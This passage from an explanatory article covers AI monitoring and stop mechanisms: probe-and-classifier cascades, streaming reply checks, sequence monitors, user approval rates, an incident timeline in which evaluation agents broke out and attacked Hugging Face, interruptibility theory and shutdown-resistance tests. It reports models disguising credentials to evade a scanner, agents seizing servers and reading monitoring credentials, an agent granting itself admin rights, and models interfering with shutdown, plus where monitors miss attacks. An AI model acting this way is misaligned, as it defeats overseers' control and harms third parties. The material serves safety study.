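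| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% is too high to justify halting a system based on the probe alone. If one short prompt in 10,000 asks for help with an attack, a million prompts would include 100 such requests. The probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so the service would block about 77 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped.

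Google's researchers therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe settles the clear cases and passes the others to a language model. With $p$ for the probe's score and two thresholds $t_0 < t_1$, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } p \le t_0 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } t_0 < p < t_1 \\ \text{raise the alarm} & \text{if } p \ge t_1. \end{cases}$$

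An alarm lets the operator run a countermeasure instead of continuing the reply. These probes read only the prompt, so the operator can do this before the user sees any of the reply.

A cascade that consulted Flash on 8% of prompts had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that beating Flash this way costs about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might rank the methods differently. Flash had an overall error of 2.04%, and the chosen probe had 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their other probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both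 did better than every probe.

The long prompts most resemble an agent's work, where one harmful step may sit among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in them, because the harmless text diluted the attacks' scores. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute a short attack's score. However, longer prompts then create more chances for a false alarm. One probe with a similar design wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts.

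### Stopping a reply partway through

Anthropic's system also monitors the reply as the model writes it. That makes the probe harder to train, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because one of the two exchanges is labelled "harmful".

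Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most suspicious. With $\bar z_t$ for the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, $y$ for the label and $\ell$ for the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, they minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange draws a large penalty, which suits a system where one alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

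Averaging scores across tokens prevents a single odd token from stopping a reply, but it delays the alarm. If the score jumps from −4 to 4 when the harmful part begins, a 16-token average turns positive only at the ninth harmful token. The live version's running average gives more weight to recent tokens but has the same kind of lag. In one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the alarm came at any point in the reply, even though a user could already have read part of a dangerous answer by then. They acknowledge that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

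In the full system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this purpose, and the final score combines the two models' outputs with nearly equal weight. Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku model, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power that a single Haiku-sized classifier would need to check all the traffic.

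Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found three or four. Even if the new system were no more robust than the old one, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the evidence of greater robustness is encouraging but thin. The cost savings are much larger than any plausible measurement error.

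### Judging a sequence of actions

The Gemini and Claude systems look for users who misuse a model. A monitor for agents also has to catch a model that oversteps while working for a user with good intentions. Checking actions one at a time can miss this, because each could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was asked to solve a problem and instead tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner recognized a credential in one of the model's commands and blocked it, the model disguised the credential and tried again, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

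OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let the session continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gives no rates for misses or false alarms. It notes that the model didn't always repeat the same misbehavior, so some sessions may have tested the monitor on easier material. OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

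### What approval rates imply

A pause that waits for the user works only if the user makes a real decision. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads everything could refuse all the dangerous ones, along with some harmless ones they don't want, and still approve 93% overall. Someone who refuses 7% at random would have the same approval rate but let through 93% of the dangerous requests. To tell these users apart, a researcher would have to insert requests known to be dangerous and count the refusals.

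Frequent approval does weaken each request as a safeguard, since people who nearly always answer yes have little reason to keep reading the requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and interrupting it, which can work well as long as they are paying attention.

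### An alert in June and an attack in July

Nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives this sequence of events, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call responders advise that it need not stop. |
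| July 5–6 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of a package server, and rebuild it. |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ends. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked. |
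| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity on its own systems. |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family. |

OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

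Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story, says it was on or around July 20. OpenAI's report describes an earlier contact on July 17, which the software developer Willison (2026) dates to July 16 in his notes on an OpenAI talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The accounts are largely compatible, because in the earlier contact OpenAI was only asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. There is little outside evidence on OpenAI's response, because METR's investigation covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

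Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took from July 9 to July 13, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds. On July 11, the busiest day in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the average was one every 11 seconds. These rates combine many agents, so each agent acted less often, but an operator has to keep up with all of them. The first run was stopped eight and a half days after the first theft of data, although the attack itself ended after about two days.

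Even after the alert on July 19, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping runs. At one action every 22 seconds, that allows about 900 actions. During those hours, agents in OpenAI's own network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took over the machine their container ran on. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials to switch off any monitoring. But an operator can rely on a stop command only if the agents can't reach the systems that carry it out.

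Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* says that language models sorting through security alerts flagged the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation. It believes that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. The system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically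 when nobody responds. At the July pace, agents could still take about 160 actions in an hour. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models, TechSpot reports.

### Why a learning agent may avoid interruption

An agent that learns by trial and error can treat interruptions as part of its task. Suppose it can either sort log files, which earns 6 points, or update a live server, which earns 10 points if it finishes and 0 if an operator halts it. If the operator halts it half the time, going to the server earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. An agent that learns from these averages will sort log files and stay away from the server, even though nobody programmed it to avoid the operator.

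Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked when learning doesn't have this effect. They model an interruption as the operator temporarily replacing the agent's chosen actions with others. The answer depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action $a$ that leads from one state to the next state $s'$. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, move the estimate towards different targets:

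$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s', a'), \qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b).$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $Q$ is the current estimate and $a'$ is the action actually taken next. Sarsa includes the forced stops in its estimate, so without discounting it values the server at 5. Q-learning uses the best available action whether or not the operator allowed it, so it values the server at 10 and keeps going there.

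Q-learning can discover that the update is worth 10 only if enough attempts go uninterrupted. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require that the agent keep exploring and that the probability of an interruption stay below 1, though it may approach 1 slowly. Under these conditions, the agent eventually behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again. They also showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Safe interruptibility removes one incentive to avoid being stopped, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to help the operator or leave the stop button working.

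Most reinforcement learning for language models uses the rewards of actual runs, so the proof for Q-learning doesn't carry over directly. In the example, developers could remove the bias by leaving interrupted runs out of training. The operator halts runs at random, so the remaining server runs would average 10 points. But a real operator mostly halts runs that are going badly, so discarding them would make risky behavior look better in training than it is.

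### Tests of shutdown in language models

In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down while solving a series of simple problems. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reports that several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. In some conditions, they did so in up to 97% of runs. The rates varied greatly with the wording and placement of the instructions. In a 2026 test by the same group, a language model controlling a robot dog prevented a person from shutting it down in some trials.

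The main objection is that the instructions conflicted, since the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind examined Palisade's setup in 2025 and found that the interference disappeared when they clearly told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models were pursuing the task rather than trying to preserve themselves.

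For an operator, that explanation is only partly reassuring. A clear instruction is easy to add in an experiment, but an agent in a long session may receive conflicting instructions. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack also describes training runs that rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One agent gave itself administrator rights to change the time on a post because the interface didn't allow it. A model with such habits could treat a stop command as another obstacle without wanting to survive. These tests involve artificial tasks and can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

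### The stop requirement in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must stop in a safe state, which for an agent could mean finishing or reversing a half-completed change. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High approval rates may be a sign of this overreliance.

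These duties are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have applied to the evaluation from which OpenAI's agents escaped.
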